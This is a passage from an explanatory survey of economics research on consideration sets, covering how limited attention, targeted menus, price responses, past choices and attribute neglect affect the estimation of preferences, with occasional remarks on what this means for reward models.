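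If someone tailors menus to customers, the mix of preferences will differ between menus. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a food-delivery platform with a sushi restaurant, Aki, and a pizzeria, Bella Napoli. Half the customers prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. When an expensive sushi restaurant called Chiyo joins, the platform shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Every customer considers every restaurant on their screen and orders from their favorite, and nobody orders from Chiyo. Aki's share is 10% among customers who don't see Chiyo and 90% among those who do. Chiyo therefore appears to make Aki more attractive, but the shares differ only because the platform shows Chiyo mostly to sushi lovers.

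Under the random attention model, these figures would imply that people prefer Aki to Chiyo. That happens to be true in Wang's example. But the orders would be the same if the pizza lovers ranked Chiyo second and Aki last, and then the inference would be wrong for half the customers. Wang proves that rational people who consider everything could produce any pattern of choices if menus are targeted the right way.

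This is a serious problem for learning from recommendation systems, since they are built to show different people different menus. A platform can avoid it by showing some menus at random. When it doesn't, Wang uses a record of how often each menu appeared to bound the choice shares that would result if everyone saw the same menu. In the example, Aki's share is exactly 50% without Chiyo and between 45% and 50% with it, so the apparent ninefold jump disappears. These bounds assume that people consider every option on the menu, so they correct for targeted menus but not for inattention.

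### Unequal responses to prices

Prices often change while the menu stays the same. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) use these price changes to estimate consideration in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*. They apply the method to Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance program for older people, where more than 90% of members stay in the plan they already have. These members may dislike switching, or they may not be looking at the alternatives.

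In the simplest version of the model, each person has a default plan and is either asleep or awake. Sleepers keep the default, and people who are awake consider every plan. The chance of being awake, μ, depends only on the price of the default, p₀. If a₀ and aⱼ are the shares of awake people who choose the default and some other plan j, the shares in the whole population are

s₀ = (1 − μ) + μ · a₀ and sⱼ = μ · aⱼ.

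Among people who are awake, demand for each plan responds equally to the other plan's price. A small rise in the default's price moves people who were almost indifferent between the plans from the default to plan j, and the same rise in plan j's price moves an equally large group of nearly indifferent people the other way. Economists call this symmetry and write it as ∂aⱼ/∂p₀ = ∂a₀/∂pⱼ, where ∂aⱼ/∂p₀ is the rate at which aⱼ changes as p₀ rises.

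In the whole population, the responses differ. A rise in the default's price affects plan j in two ways, because it moves people who are already awake and it also wakes others:

∂sⱼ/∂p₀ = μ · ∂aⱼ/∂p₀ + (dμ/dp₀) · aⱼ

A rise in plan j's price wakes nobody, so it has only one effect on the default:

∂s₀/∂pⱼ = μ · ∂a₀/∂pⱼ

By symmetry, the terms that begin with μ are equal. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves (dμ/dp₀) · aⱼ. Since aⱼ = sⱼ/μ, dividing by sⱼ gives

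(1/μ) · dμ/dp₀ = (∂sⱼ/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂pⱼ) / sⱼ.

Every term on the right-hand side of the equation is observable. Suppose plan j has 10% of the market. A $1 rise in the default's price adds 0.5 percentage points to plan j's share, while a $1 rise in plan j's price adds 0.2 points to the default's share. Dividing the 0.3-point difference by plan j's 10% share gives 0.03, so each $1 rise in the default's price increases the number of people who consider other plans by about 3%.

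That is only a rate of change, so to find the share of people who are awake, the analyst also needs a price at which that share is known. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone wakes up if the default becomes expensive enough. If the 3% rate held for another $20 and everyone was then awake, the share awake at today's price would be exp(−0.6), or 55%. If only 80% were awake at the higher price, it would be 44%. An analyst who assumes a specific formula for μ doesn't need evidence from extreme prices. With a logit curve, for example, two price levels are enough.

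The other main version gives each option its own consideration probability, φⱼ, which depends only on that option's price. People always consider the default. A change in plan j's price then affects the default both through people who compare the two plans and by changing how many people consider plan j at all. Subtracting the opposite price response again removes the first effect:

∂s₀/∂pⱼ − ∂sⱼ/∂p₀ = (1/φⱼ) · (dφⱼ/dpⱼ) · (s₀ − s₀′)

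Here s₀′ is the default's share when plan j is so expensive that nobody buys it. Learning s₀′ is much like seeing what people choose when plan j is unavailable, so this version needs something close to the menu changes that the earlier methods use. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also combine the two versions, so that people who look beyond the default consider only some of the plans.

The approach lets price affect both attention and preference, which many earlier methods ruled out. Its main restriction is that the unobserved causes of attention must be unrelated to the unobserved causes of preference. This condition fails when a person skips a plan because they expect to dislike it. After the method passed a laboratory test, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl applied it to Medicare and concluded that much of the reluctance to switch plans is due to inattention. They estimate that moving everyone to a cheaper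 plan by default would bring almost no benefit on average, because adjusting to a new plan is burdensome, but that moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

### When income effects look like inattention

The derivation assumes that a dollar matters equally whichever option a person chooses. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, show that the method can go wrong without this assumption. In their example, there are three options and everyone considers all of them. Each dollar a person has left after paying is worth 1 + λ if they chose option 1, and 1 if they chose option 2 or 3. Option 1 could be a vacation, where spending money is more useful than it is at home. With logit choice, and with q₁ and q₂ as the shares of the first two options, the price responses are

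∂q₁/∂p₂ = q₁q₂ and ∂q₂/∂p₁ = (1 + λ) · q₁q₂.

The responses are unequal whenever λ is above zero, even though everyone considers every option. An analyst who treated option 1 as the default and applied the formula from the Medicare model would get a waking rate of λq₁. With λ at 0.5 and a 40% share for option 1, the analyst would wrongly report that each unit of price raises attention by 20%.

How much this matters depends on the purchase. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that assuming people value money equally across options is a substantive restriction. It seems reasonable for two drug plans whose premiums differ by a modest amount, since the remaining money buys much the same things under either plan. It is much less safe for cars or private schools, which Bhattacharya and Martin discuss. An analyst who knows people's incomes can partially check the assumption, because in the three-option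 example choices depend on income exactly when λ is not zero. But attention may also vary with income, so if choices do depend on income, the analyst can't tell whether the cause is attention or a nonzero λ.

Symmetric price responses don't prove full consideration either. Bhattacharya and Martin show that, without income effects, responses are symmetric whenever price changes don't affect people's consideration sets, however small those sets are. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl say much the same in a footnote. Asymmetry can therefore reveal inattention only if the inattention changes with prices.

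Options A and B illustrate this well. The person considers B 30% of the time regardless of its price, so the price responses are perfectly symmetric and the estimated change in attention is zero. If the analyst then assumes that everyone considers B at some extreme price, the method will report that everyone considers it at every price. The estimate of B's value returns to −1.27, with the wrong sign, and the analyst now has a test that seems to support it. (Bhattacharya and Martin also prove that, if consideration sets are stable, analysts can measure what price changes cost consumers without knowing the sets.)

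### Bounds that allow any kind of attention

All these methods restrict how consideration sets form, and most limit how the sets can depend on preferences. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that such dependence is likely because the same hidden fact about a person, such as a shortage of cash, may shape both what they want and what they pay attention to. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) therefore allows sets to form in any way, with any connection to preferences. It assumes only that each set contains at least a known number of options, which must be two or more. This minimum is the attention floor from the experiment with payment plans, applied to a population with different preferences.

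A minimum consideration set size limits how bad a choice can be. If a menu has three options and everyone considers at least two, nobody chooses their least favorite. So if 40% of people choose an option, at most 60% can rank it last. In general, if everyone considers at least k of n options, each person's choice must be among their best n − k + 1. The analyst keeps every distribution of preferences that satisfies inequalities of this kind, which gives a range of answers. Economists call this partial identification. The range is wide when the menu is long and the minimum is small. With ten options, a minimum of two excludes only the possibility that someone chose their least favorite of the ten, and a minimum of one excludes nothing.

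Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to households choosing a deductible for car collision insurance, the part of a claim that the household pays itself. Some earlier studies that assumed full consideration had estimated risk aversion that economists found implausibly high. When consideration sets could vary, ordinary expected utility with low risk aversion could explain the choices, and at least a quarter of households were effectively indifferent to risk. For the model to explain the choices, more than three in four households must have considered only some of the deductibles. Assuming full consideration when fitting a reward model could therefore make inattention look like risk aversion.

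Another compromise is to restrict preferences and leave attention fairly free. In *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2020) assume that people's rankings of insurance policies at given prices depend only on their risk aversion, which is a single number. If the riskiest policy becomes slightly more expensive, only people who were almost indifferent between it and another policy will switch. We can calculate exactly how risk-averse those people are from the prices, and infer how many had considered both policies from the number who switch. With enough price variation, this recovers the whole distribution of risk aversion for almost any consideration process, although the simplest results require attention to be unrelated to preferences.

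Their estimates, from car and home insurance, describe households that are strongly risk-averse on average and lose about $49 each through limited consideration. In contrast, low risk aversion was enough to explain the collision data. The two studies make different assumptions and cover different types of insurance, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But an assistant choosing insurance for someone would recommend different policies depending on which estimate it used.

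The table compares what each approach needs and what it can recover.

| Approach | Data | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzini and Mariotti | Choice frequencies from several menus, including how often people take nothing | Each option has a fixed consideration probability; one stable ranking; menus unrelated to preferences | The full ranking and every consideration probability |
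| Cattaneo and colleagues | Choice frequencies from several menus | Removing an option never makes a set without it less likely; one stable ranking; menus unrelated to preferences | Part of the ranking, sometimes none |
| *Revealed Attentional Interference* | The same, plus a record of displays | The same, plus a fixed chance that a display gets through | Part of the ranking, and limits on the display's influence |
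| Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, default version | Market shares as prices vary | A dollar matters equally for every option; only the default's price wakes people; everyone wakes at an extreme price | The share awake, and what awake people choose |
| Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, separate probabilities | The same, with prices high enough to end an option's sales | A dollar matters equally; each option's consideration depends only on its own price; everyone considers it at an extreme price | Each option's consideration probability, and choices under full consideration |
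| Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle | Individual choices as prices vary widely | One number determines each person's ranking at given prices | The distribution of preferences and, with more assumptions, of attention |
| Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues | Individual choices and characteristics, with no change of menu needed | Everyone considers at least a known number of options, two or more; a known form for preferences | A range of possible preference distributions |

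## Can past choices stand in for the consideration set, and is being considered a sign of being valued?

Past choices can stand in for the consideration set when the aim is to estimate preferences, but only under conditions that often don't hold. They are a poor guide to what the person considered. Being considered is at best weak evidence of being valued, because whether a person considers an option depends on what they knew and expected before looking.

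A researcher can assume that the routes someone has taken before are the ones they consider for today's trip, which requires no theory of attention. Smart cards, phone records and supermarket loyalty cards make lists of past choices easy to compile. If the person's consideration set hasn't changed, it includes everything on the list, but it may also include options that aren't on the list.

### Why part of the set can be enough

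Leaving out an option that a person considered does less harm than including one they never considered. Logit choices keep their proportions when an option drops out, so an analyst can compare the bus with the tram without including the train. Including an option the person never considered distorts the estimate, because not choosing it is then counted as dislike. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, simulated choices among five products in which 30% of people had only two to choose from. Assuming that everyone had all five led to an average error of 57% in the estimated preference. Using lists of past choices as the sets of options kept the error below 1%.

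The economist Daniel McFadden worked out in 1978 when an analyst can safely shorten a list. He was studying where people choose to live, and there were too many homes to put in the formula. His solution was to draw a shorter list D that includes the chosen home, and then to fit

P(i | D) = exp(V(i) + ln π(D | i)) / Σ exp(V(j) + ln π(D | j)), where the sum runs over every option j in D.

Here V(i) is the value of option i, and π(D | i) is the chance of drawing list D if the person chose i. The extra term corrects for any difference in that chance between the options in D. Suppose there are ten homes, and the analyst adds two at random to the one the person chose. There are 36 ways to pick two homes from the other nine, so the chance of drawing a given list is 1/36 whichever of its three homes the person chose. The corrections are then equal and cancel out, so the ordinary logit formula works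 with just those three homes.

### Treating past choices as a sample

*Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, by Angelo Guevara, applies McFadden's theorem to a different problem. McFadden's home buyer considers everything, and the analyst shortens the list for convenience. Guevara's analyst doesn't know what the person considered, and treats their past choices as random draws from the hidden set. In that case the correction is

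π(D | i) = K · mᵢ / P(i),

where mᵢ is how many times the person has chosen i, including today, P(i) is their true chance of choosing it, and K is the same for every option on the list. After R earlier choices and today's, mᵢ / (R + 1) is the option's observed share. As R grows, this share approaches P(i), so the correction approaches K · (R + 1) for every option and cancels out.

The proof requires P(i) to stay the same on every occasion. The person's tastes, their consideration set and the options' attributes must all stay fixed, and only the random part of each choice may vary. This is more plausible for groceries, whose prices may hold for weeks, than for driving, where travel times change daily. Guevara (2022) describes a trade-off that this requirement creates in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*. Recent choices are more likely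 to share the same conditions, but a few choices give a poor estimate of P(i).

A short history can make the estimated difference in value between two options too small. Suppose the person in the example of A and B always considered both, and so chose B 73.1% of the time. With one past choice, the list contains both options only if today's choice differs from the earlier one. "A then B" is as likely as "B then A", so the person chose B in half of the usable cases, and the analyst concludes that the options are equally good. With five past choices, the estimated difference rises to about 0.77, still below the true value of 1.

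Guevara's 2026 paper reports a similar shrinkage in simulations of 1,000 people who each considered 10 of 100 options. After five past choices, the estimated weight on one attribute was 0.185, when the true weight was 0.5. The weights on the other two attributes shrank by about the same proportion, so the ratios between the weights changed little. The table shows the average error in one of these ratios.

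| Assumed set | Attributes stay fixed | Attributes vary |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 options | +32% | +32% |
| The 10 options really considered | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| Today's choice and 5 past choices | +4.6% | −13% |
| Today's choice and 10 past choices | +1.8% | −8.8% |
| Today's choice and 20 past choices | +0.8% | −4.8% |
| Today's choice and 40 past choices | +0.8% | −1.0% |

With fixed attributes, none of the errors in the estimates based on past choices was statistically distinguishable from zero. The method worked even though it didn't find the consideration set. After 40 past choices, nearly four in five lists still contained six or fewer of the ten options. An assistant could use such an estimate to learn how much more someone would pay for a quicker trip, but not how reliably they pick the better option or which routes they had thought about.

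When attributes varied, the error became negligible only after 40 past choices, by which time three-quarters of people had chosen all ten options at least once. Still, an error of −13% is much better than the +32% that came from assuming full consideration. Varying attributes may not always cause an error, since it almost disappeared when every option in the simulation had the same average level of each attribute. Guevara also cites a study of public transport by Arriagada and colleagues. It predicted later trips better by listing the routes that other travelers had taken between the same places at the same time of day than by using rules of thumb to list routes. Better prediction doesn't show that the estimated preferences were right, because habit also predicts trips well.

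*Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2022) offers another way to handle changing attributes. It fixes a mistake in the original method that Guevara had pointed out. If someone chose option 1 and then option 2, the original method also counted "1 both times" as a possible history. But someone who had chosen 1 both times would have had a consideration set without option 2, so the set itself partly revealed what the person had chosen. The corrected method compares each choice only with options the person had chosen earlier, and drops any occasion when they chose something new. From the choices 3, 5, 5 and 4, it uses only the third, when the person could have gone back to 3 but took 5 again. This allows attributes to change and the consideration set to grow. However, the method ignores the first time a person buys each option, which is when they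 show that they can prefer something new to what they already know.

### Options a person rarely chooses

Lists of past choices are most likely to miss the options that a person chooses least. If someone chooses an option 5% of the time, the chance that it is absent from ten choices is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It takes 45 choices to bring that chance down to 10%, and by then the person's tastes or the options may have changed. A robot that waited for people to demonstrate every option they could choose would face the same delay. If someone buys the same shampoo every time, their list contains only that shampoo. The logit formula gives it a probability of 100% whatever its value, so the analyst learns nothing about that value.

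Using the choices of similar people fills some gaps, but it can also add options that this person never considered, which is the more harmful kind of error.

A missing option may still get a sensible score if the reward function depends only on attributes such as price and travel time, but it won't if people like the option for something the analyst hasn't measured, such as a pleasant view from the train.

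An option's share of choices is also a poor measure of how often a person considers it. Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attention Overload* that the share is only a lower limit, because a person can consider an option and choose something better. If we knew the person's ranking, we would also have an upper limit, because whenever they consider the option, they choose either it or something they like more. For example, if they choose it 5% of the time and better options 70% of the time, they could be considering it anywhere from 5% to 75% of the time.

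### Why a considered option might be a better one

As in Hauser and Wernerfelt's model, when attention takes effort, people have a reason to focus it on promising options. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, derive consideration sets from this idea. Their consumer has beliefs about every option on the menu and can learn more before choosing, but each unit of information lowers their payoff by λ. The consumer weighs this loss against the benefit of choosing better. Under the best plan, they often ignore some options completely and never choose them. They still make mistakes among the options they consider.

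In the simplest case, exactly one option is good and the rest are bad. Rank the options by the consumer's initial belief that each is the good one, and write μₖ for the belief about the kth. The consumer considers option k if

μₖ > (μ₁ + … + μₖ) / (k + δ), where δ = exp(g / λ) − 1

and g is how much more the good option is worth than a bad one. Cheaper information makes δ larger, which lowers the cutoff and lets more options in.

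In one of their examples, there are ten options, and g and λ both equal 1. The consumer initially believes the first option has about a 22% chance of being good, the second 18%, the third 14% and the fourth 11.5%, and the chances continue to fall by a fifth from one option to the next. The first three options enter the consideration set, and the fourth falls just below the cutoff of about 11.6%. If the beliefs are accurate, each option in the set is more likely to be good than any option outside it, so being in the set is evidence of value.

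But the evidence is weak even here. The third option is only slightly more likely to be good than the fourth, and there is a 45% chance that the good option is one of the seven the consumer never looks at. The consumer learns nothing about those seven, so from their absence from the set we can infer only what the consumer believed at the start, and the consumer's choices won't correct that belief if it was wrong.

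Things become less tidy when the values of the options are independent of one another. There is still a cutoff, but it applies to the average of exp(u / λ), where u is what the option might turn out to be worth. This average favors uncertain options, because someone who can inspect an option before taking it gains from a high value and can avoid a low one. Caplin and colleagues give the example of a safe option worth 5.5 and five risky ones, each equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. The safe option has the higher expected value, but whether the consumer considers it depends on the cost of information:

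| Cost of information (λ) | What the consumer considers |
|---|---|
| 30 | Only the safe option |
| 20 | All six |
| 2 | Only the risky options |
| 1 | All six |

At a learning cost of 20, the safe option lets the consumer avoid the effort of learning. At a learning cost of 1, it is a fallback if the consumer finds that the risky options are all bad. A consumer who leaves the safe option out of the consideration set at a cost of 2 wouldn't like it any less than before.

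No simple cutoff works when the options' values are related. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. Option a is worth 5 in both, b is worth 6 in the first and 0 in the second, and c is worth 0 in the first and 15 in the second. At λ = 10, the consumer considers b and c but not a, although a is worth 5 on average and b only 3. The consumer considers b because it is the best choice when c is worthless. A reward model that scored options higher for being considered would favor b over a, but a is the better choice for anyone who has to pick one of the two without knowing the situation.

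### Attention that has little to do with value

The consumer in this model knows that every option exists. Real people can't form beliefs about a product they have never heard of, so we can't infer from its absence from their consideration set how much they would like it. Options can also enter the set without being especially good. *Attention Overload* cites eye-tracking studies in which people looked mainly at the top search results even when lower ones were more relevant. It treats whether people give more attention to better products as a question to test.

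Attention can easily be mistaken for value, as a study of chocolate advertising shows. Crawford and colleagues used records of about 130,000 snack purchases to study the chocolate that 532 British women bought away from home. They estimated how much a typical increase (one standard deviation) in exposure to a brand's television advertising added to the value of a bar. The estimate was 52.5 pence, almost the average price of a bar, when they assumed that each woman considered every bar sold in that type of shop. It was 25.9 pence when they used the corrected method and only the bars she had bought in the previous 12 months. A likely reason for the difference is that advertising also makes people notice a bar, and the first estimate includes this effect as if it were enjoyment. The true figure is unknown, and other differences between the women may have affected both estimates.

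Rewarding an option for being considered builds this kind of mistake into the estimate. Suppose an analyst has correctly estimated that B is worth 1 unit more than A in the earlier example, then adds a bonus of w times each option's consideration probability. A gains w and B gains only 0.3w, so A scores higher than B once w exceeds about 1.43. The bonus has made the person's familiarity with A part of A's reward. If an assistant then recommends A more often, the person will have even less reason to think of B.

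### Using consideration as weak evidence

There is a more careful way to use this information. An analyst who knows the consideration set C needs only that set's term from Manski's formula, which gives the chance of seeing both the set and the choice i:

P(C, i) = Q(C | r, z) · P(i | C, r),

where r is the reward function and z stands for things that affect attention but not liking, such as a random shelf position. The second factor is the usual logit formula. The first allows the set to carry information about preferences, and one simple version gives each option j a consideration probability of

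φⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + κ · rⱼ + γ · zⱼ))).

Here α sets the general level of attention, γ measures the effect of position, and κ measures how closely attention follows value. If κ is zero, being considered is not evidence of being valued. The analyst should estimate κ from data, because fixing it at a positive number assumes that attention follows value.

Even when κ is positive, the evidence may be weak. Suppose a person considers 50% of the products they would like and 40% of those they wouldn't, and that any given product has a 50% chance of being one they would like. Learning that they considered it raises that chance to about 56%, and learning that they didn't lowers it to about 45%. If the product is at eye level, where they consider 90% of the products they would like and 88% of the others, learning that they considered it raises the chance only to 50.6%.

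Leaving this evidence out is fairly safe, though it can cause errors when consideration sets depend on the unobserved part of people's tastes. Crawford and colleagues note that when the sets don't depend on it, an analyst who ignores how they form loses precision but doesn't bias the estimates. Assuming too large a κ does bias them. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) allows for some dependence between consideration and preferences in choices under risk. It divides people into types with different kinds of risk preference and lets each type have its own pattern of consideration. Within a type, it assumes that consideration is unrelated to how individuals' preferences differ.

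An analyst can't estimate κ from choices alone. Barseghyan and colleagues list other information that researchers have used, including direct evidence about the consideration sets and variables that affect either the sets or preferences, but not both. For example, a shop could randomize the positions of its products to measure how much position matters. It could also test whether people tend to consider the products they would like more, by giving them products they normally overlook and asking how much they liked them. If people liked these as much as the products they usually consider, the analyst would have no reason to infer that people value an option more because they considered it.

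Asking people what they considered is cheaper, but the answers are hard to interpret. People forget some of the options they weighed, and Guevara (2026) warns that the ones they name may just be the ones they like. Such a list might be decent evidence of preference, but an analyst who used it as a record of attention would count the same preferences twice, once in the consideration set and again in the choice from it.

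## How accurate are these methods when the truth is known?

Few studies can test how accurate these methods are, because outside a laboratory nobody knows what a person really considered or wanted. In the laboratory, one method recovered hidden consideration sets fairly well when the sets formed in the way it assumes. But people can also consider an option and overlook part of what it offers. None of the methods so far allows for this, and such oversights can distort estimated preferences just as badly.

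### Ten products from a campus bookstore

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their price method on choices where they knew which products were available. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked each student to make 50 choices among products from the university bookstore. Each screen showed only some of the ten products, usually two to seven, at prices that varied at random. Students had to look at each screen for at least ten seconds, so they had probably seen everything on it. At the end, a random draw picked one of the student's 50 choices, and the student received that product and the rest of the $25.

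A computer decided which products appeared, showing five of them much less often than the others. It was also more likely to show a product when that product's price was high, as a shop might give its most profitable goods the best positions. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then estimated consideration and preferences from the 7,450 choices without using the record of what each screen had shown. They did this once by maximum likelihood and once by matching the pattern of price responses. For comparison, they fitted a logit model that used the record and another that assumed students considered all ten products every time.

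| | Known sets | Choices only, maximum likelihood | Choices only, matching price responses | Assuming all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of $1 on a product's value (logit units) | −0.173 | −0.196 | −0.157 | −0.054 |
| Effect of $1 on a product's chance of appearing (logit units) | 0.15 | 0.137 | 0.133 | – |
| Value of a rarely shown product relative to an often shown one | +$2 | +$7 | +$4 | −$26 |

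(The last row divides the estimated difference between two of the products by the price effect.)

The model that assumed full consideration underestimated the students' dislike of high prices by more than two-thirds. Expensive products appeared more often, so students chose them more often, and the model estimated that price had little effect. It also treated rarely shown products as unpopular. The four products students liked best at equal prices were all rarely shown, and the model ranked them sixth to ninth out of ten. This is the same mistake as in the example of options A and B, but with real choices.

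Maximum likelihood ranked the same four products highest, in almost the right order, using only choices and prices. Its estimates for individual products were rough, as the $7 shows. Matching price responses also noticeably underestimated how often one common product was shown. Still, either method would have given a much better reward model than assuming full consideration.

The test was harder than a simulation because the preferences came from real students and didn't have to follow the logit formula. But a computer created the inattention by leaving products off the screen. Strictly speaking, the hidden screens were menus, since students couldn't choose a product that wasn't there. The computer decided separately for each product whether to show it, as the method assumes, and ignored what each student liked. The test therefore can't show how well the method would work for shoppers who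 skip a product because they expect to dislike it.

### Making options harder to consider

In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) varied how much effort it took to consider an option, rather than imposing inattention directly. They recruited 2,135 people online to choose from menus that offered up to five lotteries and a small sure payment. To learn what a lottery could pay, people had to add and subtract a string of two-digit numbers for each prize. The sure payment needed no arithmetic and was selected by default. Each person faced the same menu three times, first with long sums, then with shorter ones, and finally with the prizes written out.

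People's preferences over lotteries shouldn't depend on how much arithmetic they have to do, so a method that recovers preferences correctly should find the same ones at all three levels of difficulty. Experimenters can check this without knowing the true preferences.

Full consideration failed this check. It could explain both the choices made with long sums and those made with no sums, but it needed a different mix of tastes for each, so at least one of the mixes was wrong. An engineer could run a similar check on a reward model by making the same options harder to read. If the learned rewards change, the model has partly learned how hard the options were to evaluate.

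Brady and Rehbeck's model, which gives every possible consideration set a fixed weight, was consistent with the choices at every level of difficulty, with the same mix of tastes throughout. Manzini and Mariotti's simpler fixed-probability model was consistent with them only when the sums were long. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that people narrow a menu in cruder ways when the options are hard to consider.

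Their estimates from the Brady and Rehbeck model, for the menu with all five lotteries, are as follows:

| | Long sums | Shorter sums | No sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered all five lotteries | 21% | 62% | 91% |
| Missed the lottery they would have liked best | 24% | 17% | 4% |

With long sums, almost four in five people did not consider at least one option, but only about one in four ended up worse off as a result, because a small consideration set often still contains the person's favorite.

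No one recorded which lotteries people had considered, so the accuracy of these percentages depends on the model used to estimate them. The same model misranked the tablet shopper's favorite product. The experiment is strong evidence against full consideration, but weaker evidence for this particular model of limited consideration.

### Watching where people look

Eye-tracking seems to avoid the problem because it records which options a person looked at. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) asked 41 hungry students to rate 70 familiar snacks from −5 to 5. The students then had three seconds to choose from each display of 4, 9 or 16 snacks while a camera tracked their eyes.

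Participants looked at 83% of the snacks in displays of four, but 34.5%, or five or six snacks, in displays of 16. Of the snacks they had looked at, they usually chose the one they had rated highest, doing so 76% of the time with displays of four and 69% with displays of 16. Picking at random among those snacks would have given about 30% and 18%. An analyst who assumed that people considered only the snacks they had looked at would therefore avoid much of the error that comes from assuming they considered the whole display.

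Which snacks the students looked at depended little on which ones they liked. On a scale where 0 is the average snack in the display and 100 is the best, the snacks they looked at first scored only about 7 to 10. Position mattered much more. In displays of nine, students were almost 60% more likely to choose the middle snack than similar snacks elsewhere, largely because they had been staring at a cross in the center before the display appeared. A reward model that treated being looked at as a sign of value would mostly have rewarded snacks for being in the middle of the screen. People with more than three seconds to choose may be better at directing their attention to what they like.

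What someone looked at can still differ from what they considered. Students chose the best snack 83% of the time when it was the last new one they had looked at, but only 37.6% of the time when they had looked at it four snacks earlier, probably because they had forgotten it or couldn't find it again. An eye-tracker counts such a snack as seen, even though it may have dropped out of the comparison. It can also miss snacks that students did consider, since their slight tendency to look at better snacks suggests that they had roughly judged some of them from the corner of their eye.

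Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recommend including eye-tracking data in the model as one of the factors that raise the probability of consideration. In the students' case, an analyst could also have the probability that a snack is still being considered fall with the time since the person last looked at it.

### Overlooking part of an option

The methods covered so far assume that people who consider an option weigh everything that matters about it. *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025) tested what happens when they don't, using options whose true value was known to the cent.

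In the experiment, 590 people each made 80 choices between two options and were paid according to one of those choices. Option A was a stated amount of money plus a dice lottery with a cash prize. Option B was a collection of pennies, nickels and dimes, plus three colored boxes, each worth 0, 10 or 20 cents depending on its color. People had ranked the colors beforehand, and their favorites were worth the most, which made the values easy to remember. When Conlon asked at the end, 74% of people could give the value of every coin and color.

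Every attribute was money, so ten cents should have counted equally wherever it came from, but people responded most strongly to the stated amount in Option A. They responded 25% less to equally large changes in the coins, about 64% less to changes in the boxes, and 89% less to changes in the value of the lottery. The pattern was much the same among people who knew all the values, so not knowing the values doesn't explain it.

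Conlon describes this with a simple model. Let vₖ be how much a person values attribute k, and let θₖ, between 0 and 1, be how much attention they pay to it. For someone who knows what each attribute is worth,

(response to k) / (response to j) = (vₖ / vⱼ) · (θₖ / θⱼ).

An analyst sees only the left-hand side. If people respond half as much to boxes as to coins, they may value boxes half as much, or they may value both equally but give boxes half as much attention. Hidden consideration sets cause the same ambiguity, but here it arises within a single option.

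Knowing the consideration set wouldn't fix the estimated preferences. Both options were on the screen for every choice, so the assumed set of A and B was correct, but the estimates were still wrong. Supposing that people sometimes ignored Option B entirely wouldn't help either, because that would have weakened their responses to both its coins and its boxes.

#### What reminders change

After the first 20 choices, Conlon showed most people a reminder of what one attribute of Option B was worth, for example that 12 pennies add 12 cents. Conlon picked the attribute at random, and people had to show that they understood it was random. The reminders raised people's response to the attribute they described by 69%. The increase was 77% among people who already knew all the values, for whom the reminders should have changed nothing.

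Much of this attention came from elsewhere. Responses to all the other attributes together fell by about 10%, which offset three-quarters of the gain.

The reminders also suggest that when people overlook an attribute, they leave it out rather than fill in a typical value for it. Conlon calls this neglect. The reminders described high and low values equally often, so people who had been filling in a typical value would have had no reason to choose Option B more often overall. But people who saw the reminders chose it about 2 percentage points more often.

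When people ignore part of an option, their choices can suggest the opposite of what they want. On average, people thought they had a 27% chance of winning the lottery in Option A, when the true chance was about 10%. Telling them the true chance made them 5 percentage points more likely to choose Option A, because it reminded them of a prize they had been ignoring. A message that mentioned the lottery without giving the odds made them 9 points more likely to choose Option A. An analyst who knew only that people had become less optimistic about the lottery and then chose Option A more often would conclude that they preferred worse odds.

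#### Recovering the true values

Conlon then estimated how much people valued money in boxes relative to money in coins, where the right answer is 100%:

| Choices used | Estimated value of boxes relative to coins |
|---|---|
| No reminders | 53% |
| Reminders about a coin | 31% |
| Reminders about a box | 147% |
| Both kinds of reminder, paired | 110.5% |

An assistant that treated the 53% as accurate would give up ten cents in boxes to get six cents in coins. Reminders about only one attribute don't fix the problem, and the estimates from the two single-attribute reminders differ by a factor of almost five.

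The paired design compares people's response to a box when the reminder is about that box with their response to a coin when the reminder is about that coin. It gives the right answer if reminders bring both attributes up to the same level of attention, because θₖ and θⱼ then cancel out. In this experiment they roughly did, and the remaining gap of 10.5% could easily be due to chance. (Among people who knew all the values, it was on the border of statistical significance.)

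This would be harder to rely on where the true values are unknown, since Conlon needed them to check that the reminders worked equally well. The effect lasted for at least 20 choices after the reminders stopped, but it disappeared when reminders about another attribute replaced them. Anyone using the paired design would therefore need to record choices while each reminder is on the screen.

The size of the errors may be specific to this task, in which people made 80 choices with only small sums at stake. Conlon also counts as inattention anything that leads people to give an attribute too little weight, which could include the effort of converting a color into cents. The cause matters little for a reward model, because the attribute gets too low a score either way. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl say their method deals with inattention to whole options, and they leave open when choices alone can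 reveal inattention to attributes.

### Who would switch back to the old plan?

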